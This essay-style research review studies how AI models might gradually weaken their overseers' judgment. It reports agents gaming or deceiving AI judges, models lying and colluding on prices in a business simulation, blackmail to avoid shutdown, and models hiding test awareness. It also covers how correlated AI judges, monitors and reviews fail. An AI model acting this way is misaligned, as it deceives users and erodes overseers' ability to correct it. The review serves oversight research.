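A developer can retrain a model within hours if it uses methods they dislike, but customers have no such control over an advertiser's staff. The corporate record therefore overstates the risk from AI for failures that someone can measure.

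Training removes only behavior that a judge can score. Zhang and colleagues found that standard tests for flattery and empathy missed the lowered bar in their models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) warns that automated research on tasks that are hard to supervise may look convincing but contain errors that neither people nor AI agents notice. Overseer shaping is a likely case, because it can affect the people who write the tests.

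The agents that search for fixes can also exploit their judges. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight cases, an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan so that the AI reviewing its proposal would approve it. None of those eight attempts produced one of the three best methods for fixing the failure it targeted.

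## Competition among AI models: experiments and measurements

Hanson hopes that rival persuaders will check one another, which assumes that AI systems are rivals. People who worry that AI will shape its overseers often assume instead that each overseer faces a single optimizer. Which assumption fits depends on whether we count one model, one developer's models or the whole industry's models as "one AI".

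### One model, one developer or one industry

Copies of one model have the same parameters and therefore the same dispositions. A company that runs a thousand copies has one supplier with a thousand workers. If one copy leads a manager to stop asking for sources, every copy that later works for that manager benefits. A second copy is also of limited use as a check on the first, because it tends to miss what the first one missed.

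Developers usually train several models, which share much of their data and methods but can still behave differently. *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) examined emails that 13 leading models sent one another in a business simulation. The share of emails containing falsehoods, manipulation, threats or collusion ranged from 3.5 to 38.1 percent, depending on the model. The standard deviation of these rates averaged 10 percentage points among models from the same developer, but was only about 2 between developers' averages. A model's developer was therefore a poor guide to how it behaved, although the rates for some models are rough because those models sent few emails.

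Separate developers compete for customers, so a hospital that buys AI systems can use that rivalry to its advantage. But developers seldom compete for the approval of the same internal overseers. The raters who score one developer's answers don't usually score a competitor's, and a manager deciding whether to release a new model chooses among versions that her own company trained. Competition therefore mostly protects customers and gives little protection to the overseers who shape a model's training.

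### When competition protects a user

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2025) works out when a user can do as well with several biased AI systems as with one that fully shares her aims. In one example, a doctor consults systems funded by drug companies. Each system favors both good treatment and its sponsor's drug. If all the relevant companies take part, these biases cancel out, because a prescription that favors one company costs the others a sale.

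Let *u*(*a*, *y*) be the value to the user of taking action *a* when the true state of the world is *y*, and let *Uᵢ*(*a*, *y*) be its value to provider *i*. The main condition is that, for some weights *wᵢ* that are zero or more and some constant *c*,

*u*(*a*, *y*) ≈ *w*₁*U*₁(*a*, *y*) + … + *wₖUₖ*(*a*, *y*) + *c*.

Adding providers with different biases makes the condition easier to meet. If it holds and a perfectly aligned AI could have led the user to her best action, she can also find that action by consulting the biased providers. Collina and colleagues prove a similar result for a user who tests every provider and then signs up with the best one.

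A bias that all the providers share remains after averaging. Suppose two drug companies each gain 1 when a doctor prescribes that company's drug. With equal weights, the average bias is ½ whenever she prescribes either drug. If every patient needs one of the two drugs, this ½ is a constant and does no harm. But if some patients need only rest, the average favors drugs over rest, and no choice of weights fixes that. The breweries' shared promotion of beer-drinking is a bias of this kind.

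The theory also assumes that the user knows how each system will respond and that her aims stay fixed. It therefore applies more to withheld information than to overseer shaping, which changes those aims.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the result to many users with different aims. Under a similar condition, providers that tailor their models to each user end up serving every user as well as a fully aligned model would. In the simulated therapy experiment, tailoring let a model harm a few users without the others noticing. No rival was competing for the harmed users, whereas in the theory every provider can offer them a better model.

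Copies of one model can also be rivals if a developer rewards them for competing. Collina and colleagues compare their approach to "debate," a proposed method in which two AI systems argue about a claim and a person picks the winner. Each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes. Two copies of one model could argue the two sides, but neither could point out a mistake that both overlook.

### Training models to win over an audience

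In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) tested how training models to win over an audience affects their honesty. Two small models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions for each product, candidate or story. An audience of 20 personas, all played by another language model, chose between them, and training reinforced the winner. A second training method, text feedback, also taught the model to predict what the audience members thought of the two versions.

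Another AI then checked the results for problems such as misrepresentation and disinformation. These are some of the figures for text feedback.

| What the checker looked for | Before training | After training | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama: misrepresentation in sales | 2.28% | 2.60% | +14.0% |
| Qwen: misrepresentation in sales | 0.91% | 1.27% | +39.6% |
| Llama: disinformation in elections | 5.08% | 6.41% | +26.2% |
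| Qwen: populist rhetoric in elections | 26.69% | 29.87% | +11.9% |
| Qwen: disinformation on social media | 1.66% | 4.79% | +188.6% |
| Llama: disinformation on social media | 7.78% | 5.53% | −28.9% |

Five checks on two models under two forms of training give 20 measures, of which 18 rose. The two that fell both measured Llama's disinformation on social media. When El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience described by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies, 7 of the 20 fell. Populist rhetoric and misrepresentation in sales rose with both audiences, so those results are the best supported.

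Several of the changes are large only in relative terms. Llama's 14 percent rise in misrepresentation amounts to about three more pitches out of 1,024. In two of the checker's three runs, it flagged exactly the same share of pitches before and after training. The abstract of *Moloch's Bargain* pairs the 14 percent rise with a 6.3 percent gain in sales, but the two figures come from different forms of training.

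The persuasive gains carried over to people. Participants were shown two descriptions and asked which would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained Llama model's text over the original model's in 520 of 925 comparisons (56.2 percent).

El and Zou describe their results as a harm caused by market competition, but the two competing answers in training came from one model. Ranking a model's answers and reinforcing the favorite is much the same as ordinary training on human feedback. No competitor was learning at the same time, and none could tell the audience that a claim was false. The experiment shows that optimizing for approval can make a model less honest, but not whether competition makes the problem better or worse. To find out, researchers would have to vary the number of independently trained sellers and let them answer one another's claims.

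### Rivals that write to each other

The AI models in the simulation that Li and colleagues studied did have rivals. Usually four models each ran a vending-machine business at the same location for a simulated year, and each was scored on its own profit. Their instructions were to run the business profitably, and neither encouraged nor forbade deception. Of the 2,583 emails the models sent one another over 20 of these simulated years, 12.6 percent were misaligned. About 65 percent of the misaligned emails contained a false factual claim, and about 21 percent involved collusion. In one email, Claude Opus 4.6 invited Gemini 3 Pro to join a pricing agreement, including $3.00 for water, to "keep margins healthy for everyone."

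Models can propose to cooperate at customers' expense even when they come from different developers. A model that had recently received a misaligned email from a competitor had 1.65 times the odds of sending one back. But collusion appeared in fewer than 3 percent of all emails, and many of the false claims may have been mistakes. Summaries of the models' reasoning were available for 218 flagged cases and confirmed a bad intention in only 33, though such summaries can omit intentions. Because the emails went to other sellers, they are only indirect evidence of how a model would treat an overseer.

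### How alike are rival models?

Rivals can also fail users in the same way without any agreement, because they are alike. Researchers call everyone in a field relying on the same algorithm "algorithmic monoculture", by analogy with a crop whose plants are all vulnerable to the same disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) showed that employers can make worse hires overall when they all adopt the same algorithm, even if it is more accurate than the method each used before. If two employers share a ranking of applicants and the first hires the top candidate, the second has to choose from the rest using a ranking with the same mistakes. A separate ranking, even a slightly less accurate one, would assess the applicants independently.

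Later work disputes how much harm algorithmic monoculture does. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, doubt that it makes applicants more likely to be rejected everywhere. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that, in one kind of hiring market, it poses no grave risk to overall welfare. These arguments apply less well to oversight, because an employer that rejects one good applicant can still hire another, while nothing stops a dangerous error that every checker misses.

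*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often models make the same mistakes, using their answers to thousands of multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Among 349 models, the figures were 42 percent and 13 percent. Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often. More accurate models also agreed on wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies.

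Some wrong answers seem right to almost everyone, so random guessing is a weak baseline for judging how often models fail together. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, accounted for this by estimating how attractive each question's wrong answers were to other models. Pairs of models still failed together more than expected. The excess was about half as large among the pairs whose writing patterns differed most as among the most similar pairs. Tieman and Markou measured this similarity by testing how much more a compression program could shorten one model's text when it could use the other's. Comparing only the meaning of the models' answers did not predict which pairs would fail together.

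Evidence that models also converge on open-ended questions is weaker. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) reported that models from many developers gave strikingly similar answers, such as comparing time to a river or a weaver. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with 15 newer models. Rivers appeared in 80.5 percent of the answers and weavers in 13.6 percent, and the rest were many rarer comparisons. Time was also one of the least varied of the 12 topics tested. The original study had no human answers for comparison, and people asked the same question might mention rivers too. Even so, pairs of answers to one prompt passed the original study's similarity threshold two to three times as often as pairs that expressed different ideas.

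The similarity among AI models most relevant to overseer shaping is their tendency to please users. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) found that 11 leading models affirmed users' actions 50 percent more than people did, even when users described deceiving or manipulating someone. A user who switches from one of these models to another is likely to find the same flaw. Sycophancy need not make every conversation harmful. In the experiments reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an overly agreeable chatbot still made users' behavior less polarized on average.

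### Why three judges can be worth fewer than two

Developers often have several AI models judge the same answer, expecting that one will catch what another misses. If there are *n* judges and the average correlation between their errors is ρ, they provide about as much independent evidence as

*n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. With no correlation this equals *n*, and with perfect correlation it equals 1. However many judges a developer adds, the result can never exceed 1/ρ.

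In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers decide whether one sentence follows from another, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 people. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two answers. Some of these judges were small open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

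| Panel | Judges | Average error correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: models from seven developers | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Hossain and colleagues: three Gemini models | 3 | 0.42 | 1.6 |
| Hossain and colleagues: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues: all six of these leading models | 6 | 0.44 | 1.9 |
| Hossain and colleagues: the six plus five small open-weight models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

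In Kohli's test, all nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while nine independent judges of the same ability would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the nine agreed, they were right 90.9 percent of the time, whereas nine independent judges who agreed would almost never have been wrong. The panel was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best member 71.8 percent. The same calculation for human annotators gave between 4.0 and 5.8 independent votes on the three sets of questions, so people's errors overlapped less than the models'. A market with many human critics is therefore too hopeful a precedent for a panel of AI critics.

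Choosing judges from different developers did not solve the problem. For the leading models that Hossain and colleagues tested, the average correlation was 0.42 between developers and 0.40 among the Gemini models. Suppose two judges are each wrong with probability *p*. If the first is wrong, the chance that the second is wrong too is

*p* + ρ(1 − *p*).

The GPT, Claude and Grok judges were each wrong about 8 percent of the time. If their errors were independent, a second judge would catch 92 percent of the first one's mistakes. With a correlation of 0.56 between their errors, it catches only about 40 percent.

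A small open-weight judge was wrong about a third of the time, but its errors had an average correlation of only 0.07 with those of the leading models. A similar calculation suggests that it would catch about 55 percent of a leading model's mistakes, more than another leading model would, but would also disagree with about a third of the correct judgments. This helps explain why adding weaker judges provided more independent evidence but didn't always improve the vote. On this test, the GPT, Claude and Grok panel was right 93.3 percent of the time, and the mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5 percent of the time. On a set of safety questions, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel scored 71.3 percent and the three-model panel 68.0 percent.

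### Judges that favor models like themselves

An AI judge that relies on its own knowledge accepts a wrong answer if it would have made the same mistake. Kim and colleagues found that judges therefore overrated models less accurate than themselves, especially models from the same developer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) found in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* that this favoritism extends beyond a model's own family. They had nine models judge answers from a range of other models. One large Qwen judge marked 71 percent of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67 percent of a large Llama model's, even though the small Qwen model got 41 percent right on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model got 51 percent. All nine judges gave higher marks to models whose pattern of mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers adjusted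 for accuracy.

More recent results are mixed. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), every AI judge ranked its own medical answers higher than outside judges ranked them, and favored answers from its own model family by about as much. Showing the judges which model wrote each answer changed the bias by only about 8 percent, so hiding names does little to reduce it. But *CAREBench* (2026), a test of how models handle risks to children, found no strong evidence that judges graded their own families more leniently. Such favoritism is hard to measure, since a judge may prefer its own family's answers because they really are better, as *Who Judges Matters* (2026) points out.

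An AI that optimizes for a similar model's approval has an advantage few sellers have, because it can exploit a judge that already tends to miss its mistakes.

### What rivals and outside testers can catch

Even a partly independent checker is better than none. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) studied 37 models that solved problems and checked solutions, and measured how much accuracy improves if a solver keeps trying until the checker accepts an answer. Suppose a solver is right 60 percent of the time and its checker accepts 90 percent of right answers. If the checker also accepts 75 percent of wrong answers, about 64 percent of the accepted answers are right, compared with about 82 percent if it accepts only 30 percent of wrong ones.

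Results improved most when the model checking the answers came from a different family than the solver, less when it came from the same family, and least when the solver checked itself. Stronger models were better at checking models from other families, but no better at checking themselves. The gains from checking were largest in mathematics and logic, and shrank as solver and checker became more alike. Rival models may therefore be more useful for finding errors in a proof than for noticing that a manager has become too trusting.

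A second model can also help detect errors without access to the right answer. *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal* (2026) compared the uncertainty of the model that wrote an answer with that of another model reading it. The reader's uncertainty was often the better sign of an error when the reader was much more accurate than the writer, but the writer's own uncertainty worked better when the two were about equally accurate.

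In all these studies, researchers told the checker to look for errors. The studies show what rival models can catch when asked, but not whether a competing company would ask its model to check or would publish what it found. As the hotel example showed, a company may have no reason to warn its rival's customers.

Outside testers don't depend on winning those customers. They can also detect when a model is too agreeable, which an individual user can't easily tell from a single sympathetic reply. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* compared 54 models from eight companies through the interfaces those companies sell. But ranking models against one another can miss a flaw they all share. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* found such a flaw by comparing the models with people.

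Records can provide another independent standard. Li and colleagues used ordinary software to check claims in the vending emails against the simulation's event log. They also had models from three developers classify the emails. In 339 of the 472 cases where these judges disagreed, the disagreement arose before the software checked anything, because one judge had failed to pick out a claim that needed checking.

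## Deployed systems: users who can leave and overseers who can retrain

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

Several checks can also all miss the same flaw in a product that millions of people use. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because it flattered users. In the fullest account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI admits that the updated model also validated people's doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

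OpenAI trains such updates on several scores, including whether an answer is correct, safe and liked by users. The April update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Other changes affected the model's memory of past conversations and its use of fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its main score, which had been limiting flattery.

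A modest change in weights can reverse the direction of training. Suppose flattery lowers an answer's main score by 2 and raises its user score by 3, and the user score carries a fraction *w* of the total weight. Flattery then changes the total by

3*w* − 2(1 − *w*) = 5*w* − 2.

Training removes flattery if *w* is below 0.4 and adds it if *w* is above 0.4. A small change in *w*, such as from 0.35 to 0.45, therefore reverses the gradient pressure at every step.

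Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated tests of the model's abilities and behavior, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests, which mostly concerned malicious users. Then it gave the update to a small number of ordinary users and compared their ratings and usage with those of people who had the old version. The comparison suggested that they liked it. None of these checks measured flattery. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each new model at length, said its behavior "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favorable numbers and released the update.

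The release began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday. By Sunday, the company had concluded from usage data, internal signals and user feedback that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

The people in the trial and the people who complained came from the same public, but only the complaints revealed the problem, because the trial measured averages. Suppose 60 percent of users slightly prefer the flattering version, 39 percent don't care and 1 percent find it alarming. The average result favors release. In a trial of 10,000 people, the 100 alarmed users each see only their own conversations. Among 100 million users, a million are alarmed, and they can publicly post what the model told them. Hayek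 expected buyers to learn from one another's example in much this way. OpenAI's account doesn't separate the effect of public complaints from that of its own monitoring, so the public may deserve only part of the credit.

The change was also sudden, so users could compare the new model with the one they had talked to the week before. They couldn't have made that comparison if the model had grown equally flattering over two years. The update exploited a liking for praise that people already had. It couldn't have changed their standards much in a weekend, and people whose standards have changed are less likely to complain.

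### Whether people come back to flattery

OpenAI's trial suggests that people like a flattering model at first. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* reports two experiments with 1,604 participants that support this. Participants who consulted a sycophantic model about a personal conflict became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. Yet they rated its answers higher, trusted it more and said they were more willing to use it again.

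Users who say they would return to an AI may not do so, and they may tire of its praise after a month. Their preference for agreement may also be small, as it was in some of the data Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined, but training can amplify even a small preference.

*Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a post on OpenAI's user forum, quotes the company's first explanation of the April failure: it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not allowed for how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. The obvious remedy, rewarding a model for what users think of it months later, would discourage flattery that users tire of, much as YouTube's longer horizons were meant to discourage clickbait. But if a developer measured success by whether users came back, it would also reward the model for making users attached to it.

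### The campaign to keep GPT-4o

On August 7, 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default model in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. GPT-4o had been the default for 451 days, according to *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026). Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI reversed its decision within 24 hours because so many paying customers asked it to. On January 29, 2026, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice that it would remove GPT-4o again (OpenAI, 2026). Fortune reported that users again protested, partly because they found the newer model cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). OpenAI still removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13.

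OpenAI said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose GPT-4o each day, which is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. That figure understates the attachment. OpenAI had brought the model back for paying customers, so the share among people who could choose it must have been higher.

Wu collected 61,846 public posts with the hashtag from August 2025 to March 2026. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, examined 1,482 English-language posts from nine days in August. They came from 381 accounts, about four posts each, so they show what committed campaigners thought but are weak evidence about ordinary users. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, 13 percent described depending on it for work, and 6 percent did both. One student told OpenAI's chief executive that GPT-5 was "wearing the skin of my dead friend." *The GPT-4o Shock*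 (2025) quotes a Japanese user who cried all morning, but also an English-speaking user who complained that the new version contradicted itself.

Any of these people could have switched to another company's chatbot, and in one post that Lai quotes, a user considers getting used to Google's Gemini. But no other company sold GPT-4o, and attachment to a particular model makes every alternative look worse. The campaigners stayed and demanded it back. Wu and Lai both draw on the economist Albert Hirschman, who distinguished "exit," leaving a supplier, from "voice," complaining to get the supplier to change.

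In April, voice helped remove a flattering update, and in August it brought back a model that many users loved for its warmth. User protest therefore can't be relied on to correct a model, because it favors whatever users already like. OpenAI undid the April update after people had used it for a few days, but it needed 190 days and two attempts to retire the model restored in August, which people had used for more than a year. This difference is what we would expect if attachment grows with use, though the two cases also differed in many other ways.

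Neither Wu nor Lai can show that GPT-4o changed what its users wanted, because neither measured what those users wanted before they used it. Some campaigners had spent months learning to work with the model and had good reason to object to losing it. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) interprets the protest as grief over a lost attachment rather than a reasoned judgment about lost capability, which fits the posts about companionship better than the posts about work. It also reports one researcher's warning that the attachment is itself a safety concern, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement.

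This can happen without the model planning it. If training makes the model warm because users reward warmth, some users will become attached, and some of those will put pressure on the developer. OpenAI says that feedback from GPT-4o's users "directly shaped" its successors GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, including their personality. If GPT-4o created some of the demand for its manner, then OpenAI satisfied a want that its own product had created, which is Galbraith's dependence effect. It is equally possible that people had always wanted a warm chatbot and GPT-4o was the first to offer one. Either way, OpenAI kept the power to decide and eventually used it, so users influenced the company without controlling it.

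### Who the overseers are

Users oversee a model only to the extent that its developer trains on their reactions or listens to their complaints. Paid raters also compare the model's answers, and the developer's staff decide which ratings to use, how to weigh them and which version to release.

Developers write down some of their standards. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behavior that Anthropic intends for its Claude models. In the podcast episode *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss how the company uses this 20,000-word document, both to train Claude on example answers and to train it by scoring its answers. AI graders apply such standards to far more answers than people could read. Outside evaluators test models or review what developers claim about them.

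AI models already help with several of these jobs. The constitution lists "several Claude models" among its authors. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which assesses the dangers of the company's own models, includes Claude's review of the part on misalignment. Claude may well have improved both documents, and its involvement is no evidence that it lowered anyone's standards. But a model that helps write the standard, apply it and review the result is taking over some of the independent sources of judgment that Hayek relied on.

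### What a small group of overseers lacks

People who work for one developer tend to have similar training, read the same internal documents and trust the same tests, so they often overlook the same things. OpenAI's automated tests, safety tests and user trial all missed the model's flattery, though they looked like three separate checks. The expert testers, the smallest group, came closest to detecting it. OpenAI describes them as designers who had absorbed its written standard for model behavior, which discourages flattery. So a small group can notice a problem that doesn't show up in thousands of ratings, if it judges by a standard that didn't come from those ratings. The weakness in April was that nobody had decided beforehand how much the testers' unease should count.

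Overseers also find it hard to leave. A customer who distrusts a chatbot can stop using it, but a developer may depend on its model to check that same model. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the company's search for cases in which Claude had gained access to real computer systems during security exercises that were supposed to be simulations. A first scan of about 481 million records of Claude's activity picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, which Claude then reviewed. At five minutes each, a person would need about 380 working years to review them. Without Claude, Anthropic would know less about what Claude had done. It could use a competitor's model instead, though leading models make many of the same errors.

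The public also includes people who have hardly used a product, and their reactions show how far its regular users' standards have shifted. For example, passengers who rarely fly still notice how little legroom there is. But a developer's staff may use its latest model every working day. If they all gradually stop asking it for sources, none of them will look unusual to the others, and the developer will have nobody on staff whose standards haven't changed.

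### Choosing what to reward

Despite these handicaps, overseers can retrain a model, while customers have no such power over a firm. How well retraining works depends on how far its effects extend to situations that weren't part of the training.

Anthropic found in 2025 that models from several companies, including its own Claude 4, sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to remove this behavior through training. In one set of experiments, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of additional training and measured how often it misbehaved in three scenarios: blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

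| Additional training | Amount of text (tokens, or word fragments) | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of good behavior in similar scenarios | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | about 30 million | about 3% |
| More of the same | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million | about 1% |
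| The same advice, without a final rewriting of the answers | about 3 million | 19% |

Training Claude on examples of advice to users gave the most encouraging result, because what it learned carried over to a quite different situation. In those examples Claude only talks to a person who has a dilemma, while in the tests it has to act in one itself. In further experiments, the researchers cut the rate of blackmail from 65 to 19 percent by training models on documents about Claude's constitution and stories in which AIs behave well. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

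The table also shows how much the results depend on the judge. Claude Sonnet 4 produced the advice by drafting answers, comparing each with the relevant part of the constitution and rewriting it to fit. Leaving out this revision step lost nearly all the benefit. When Kutasov and colleagues chose examples of good behavior with the reward model they used at the time, the results were worse than the 15 percent in the second row. They believe this reward model was poor at recognizing proper behavior in such scenarios. The developers had the same power to retrain in each case, but retraining mostly failed unless a sound standard guided it.

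Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained models on documents about a written standard before teaching them from examples. They found that two models given identical examples could end up with different values, depending on which standard the documents described. A developer whose standard had slipped could therefore pass the lower standard on to a model, even if the examples were good.

Training aimed directly at a test can make matters worse by hiding the problem. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling a blackmail test, and the model almost never blackmailed anyone in that test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer kind of training. A developer that looked only at the blackmail test would have thought both models were safe.

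Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, gave a less hopeful summary of Anthropic's experience seven months later. Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier results. Kutasov and colleagues had also found that the most obvious kind of training generalizes poorly, and they tested their better methods mainly on Anthropic's small and medium-sized models. They also warned that these methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if other parts of its training rewarded cheating.

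Overseer shaping is harder to recognize than blackmail, which is easy to spot in a single record of what a model did. With shaping, each answer may look fine, and the harm is in how people judge later answers. A developer could probably train away some of this shaping by rewarding models for citing sources and pointing out their own mistakes. Confirming that the training had worked would be much harder, because the developer would have to track people's judgment over months.

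### Restoring, replaying and inspecting

OpenAI needed about a day to bring back the earlier GPT-4o. A firm can withdraw a campaign as quickly, but that doesn't undo its effect on people's tastes. Likewise, restoring last year's model doesn't return its overseers' preferences to what they were last year. They may even dislike the old model, as people dislike going back to a slower computer, and take their dislike as proof that the new one is better.

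Developers also control which versions of a model others can study. Wu notes that OpenAI never issued a fixed, dated copy of the later version of GPT-4o, and that it removed the changing version from its API four days after retiring the model from ChatGPT. Outside researchers can no longer run that version through the API to study how it affected its users.

AI developers can also feed a recorded conversation to two versions of a model and compare their answers, whereas a firm cannot send last year's customers through the same year again with different commercials. *AI Safety at the Frontier*, a digest of new research, reports that developers can measure misbehavior more accurately by replaying real conversations and simulating a model's deployment. But only the model's side of a conversation can be rerun. The user's later messages were replies to the original answers, so a replay can't show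 how a person would have changed after a year with the other version.

Records help even without a replay if somebody searches the right ones. Anthropic's first search for break-ins covered about 141,000 records and found three incidents. It missed a group of records that also involved internet access and contained a fourth incident. The company found these only while gathering material to share with an outside evaluator. A much larger search then found nothing else as serious. Software can easily look for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, but nobody has a comparable list of signs that a manager is becoming too trusting.

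Developers can also look inside a model. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one model to describe in words the numbers that represent another model's internal state, and a third to reconstruct those numbers from the description. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. When Anthropic used the method on Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, it found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

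Methods like this are becoming more important because reading what a model writes may reveal less than it used to. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. An advertiser's private intentions are similarly hidden from its customers, but customers have no way to inspect them. Overseers using these methods might uncover a model's plan to make them more lenient.

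But if a model shapes people merely as a by-product of writing confidently, an inspector may find only that it writes confidently. Someone has to measure the change in the people themselves.

### What an outside review could establish

An outside evaluator with enough access can check whether insiders' judgment is still sound. A consumer magazine can buy a washing machine to test without asking the manufacturer, but an AI evaluator needs the developer's permission to see internal records or unreleased models.

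In its *Risk Report*, Anthropic argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR, an independent organization that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or stop its publication, but it redacted nothing, and METR kept all its conclusions.

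The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because Anthropic's training and safeguards would have held back more capable ones. They described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

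So the review could support Anthropic's conclusion without supporting much of the reasoning behind it. Reassurance based on limited ability also stops being valid as models improve. And if Anthropic's staff had become too easily satisfied, a reviewer who saw only their report would be relying on evidence the staff had chosen.

Better access is possible. Anthropic shared extensive unpublished data for METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026). Anthropic could still redact non-public information, but METR could say whether its findings depended on anything removed. METR again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. This review covered a different danger, the automation of AI research, so better access may not explain why METR disagreed with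 Anthropic about the threshold.

### Keeping the judges' standards steady

Retraining, restoring, replaying and inspecting help with failures that overseers recognize. If the overseers' own judgment is at fault, they may not use these powers, or may use them to train the next model to a lower standard. To guard against this, a developer has to evaluate its overseers' judgment as well as its models.

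A developer can check whether reviewers' standards have changed by having them judge old work again. Suppose reviewers rejected 20 percent of a model's reports in January and reject 12 percent in December. The model may have improved, or the reviewers may have become more lenient. If the developer mixes January's reports in with December's without labeling them, and the reviewers now reject only 15 percent of the old ones, they have become more lenient. About five points of the eight-point drop come from that leniency and three from better reports. Telling 15 percent from 20 percent reliably takes about 900 independent judgments in each month, by the sample-size formula for advertising experiments.

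Some of that movement may be an improvement, because experienced reviewers learn that certain objections don't matter. The developer can investigate by checking, for example, whether the disputed reports' claims are true and their sources exist. It can also show January's reports to people who haven't worked with the model. If they reject 20 percent, as the reviewers once did, the reviewers' work with the model is a more likely cause of the change than, say, a general shift in what people expect from reports.

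A standard written in advance helps in a similar way, and seems to have helped OpenAI's testers. After the April failure, OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the user trials look good. Such a rule is most useful if the company settles it before anyone grows fond of the new model. It should still be possible to change the standard, since a permanent one would lock in its writers' mistakes. When overseers change it, they can record why and judge the same work by both versions to see what difference the change makes.

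People who have not worked with a model are harder to find than a written standard. They also know less about the model's typical faults, so they are more useful for showing that standards have drifted than for replacing experienced reviewers. OpenAI planned an early testing phase for users who volunteer, but volunteers are likely to be enthusiasts who already use ChatGPT heavily. A developer would do better to recruit people who seldom use its products. It would have to keep recruiting new people, because they become more familiar with the model with each round of judging.

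## The legal record: who answers when judgment is manipulated

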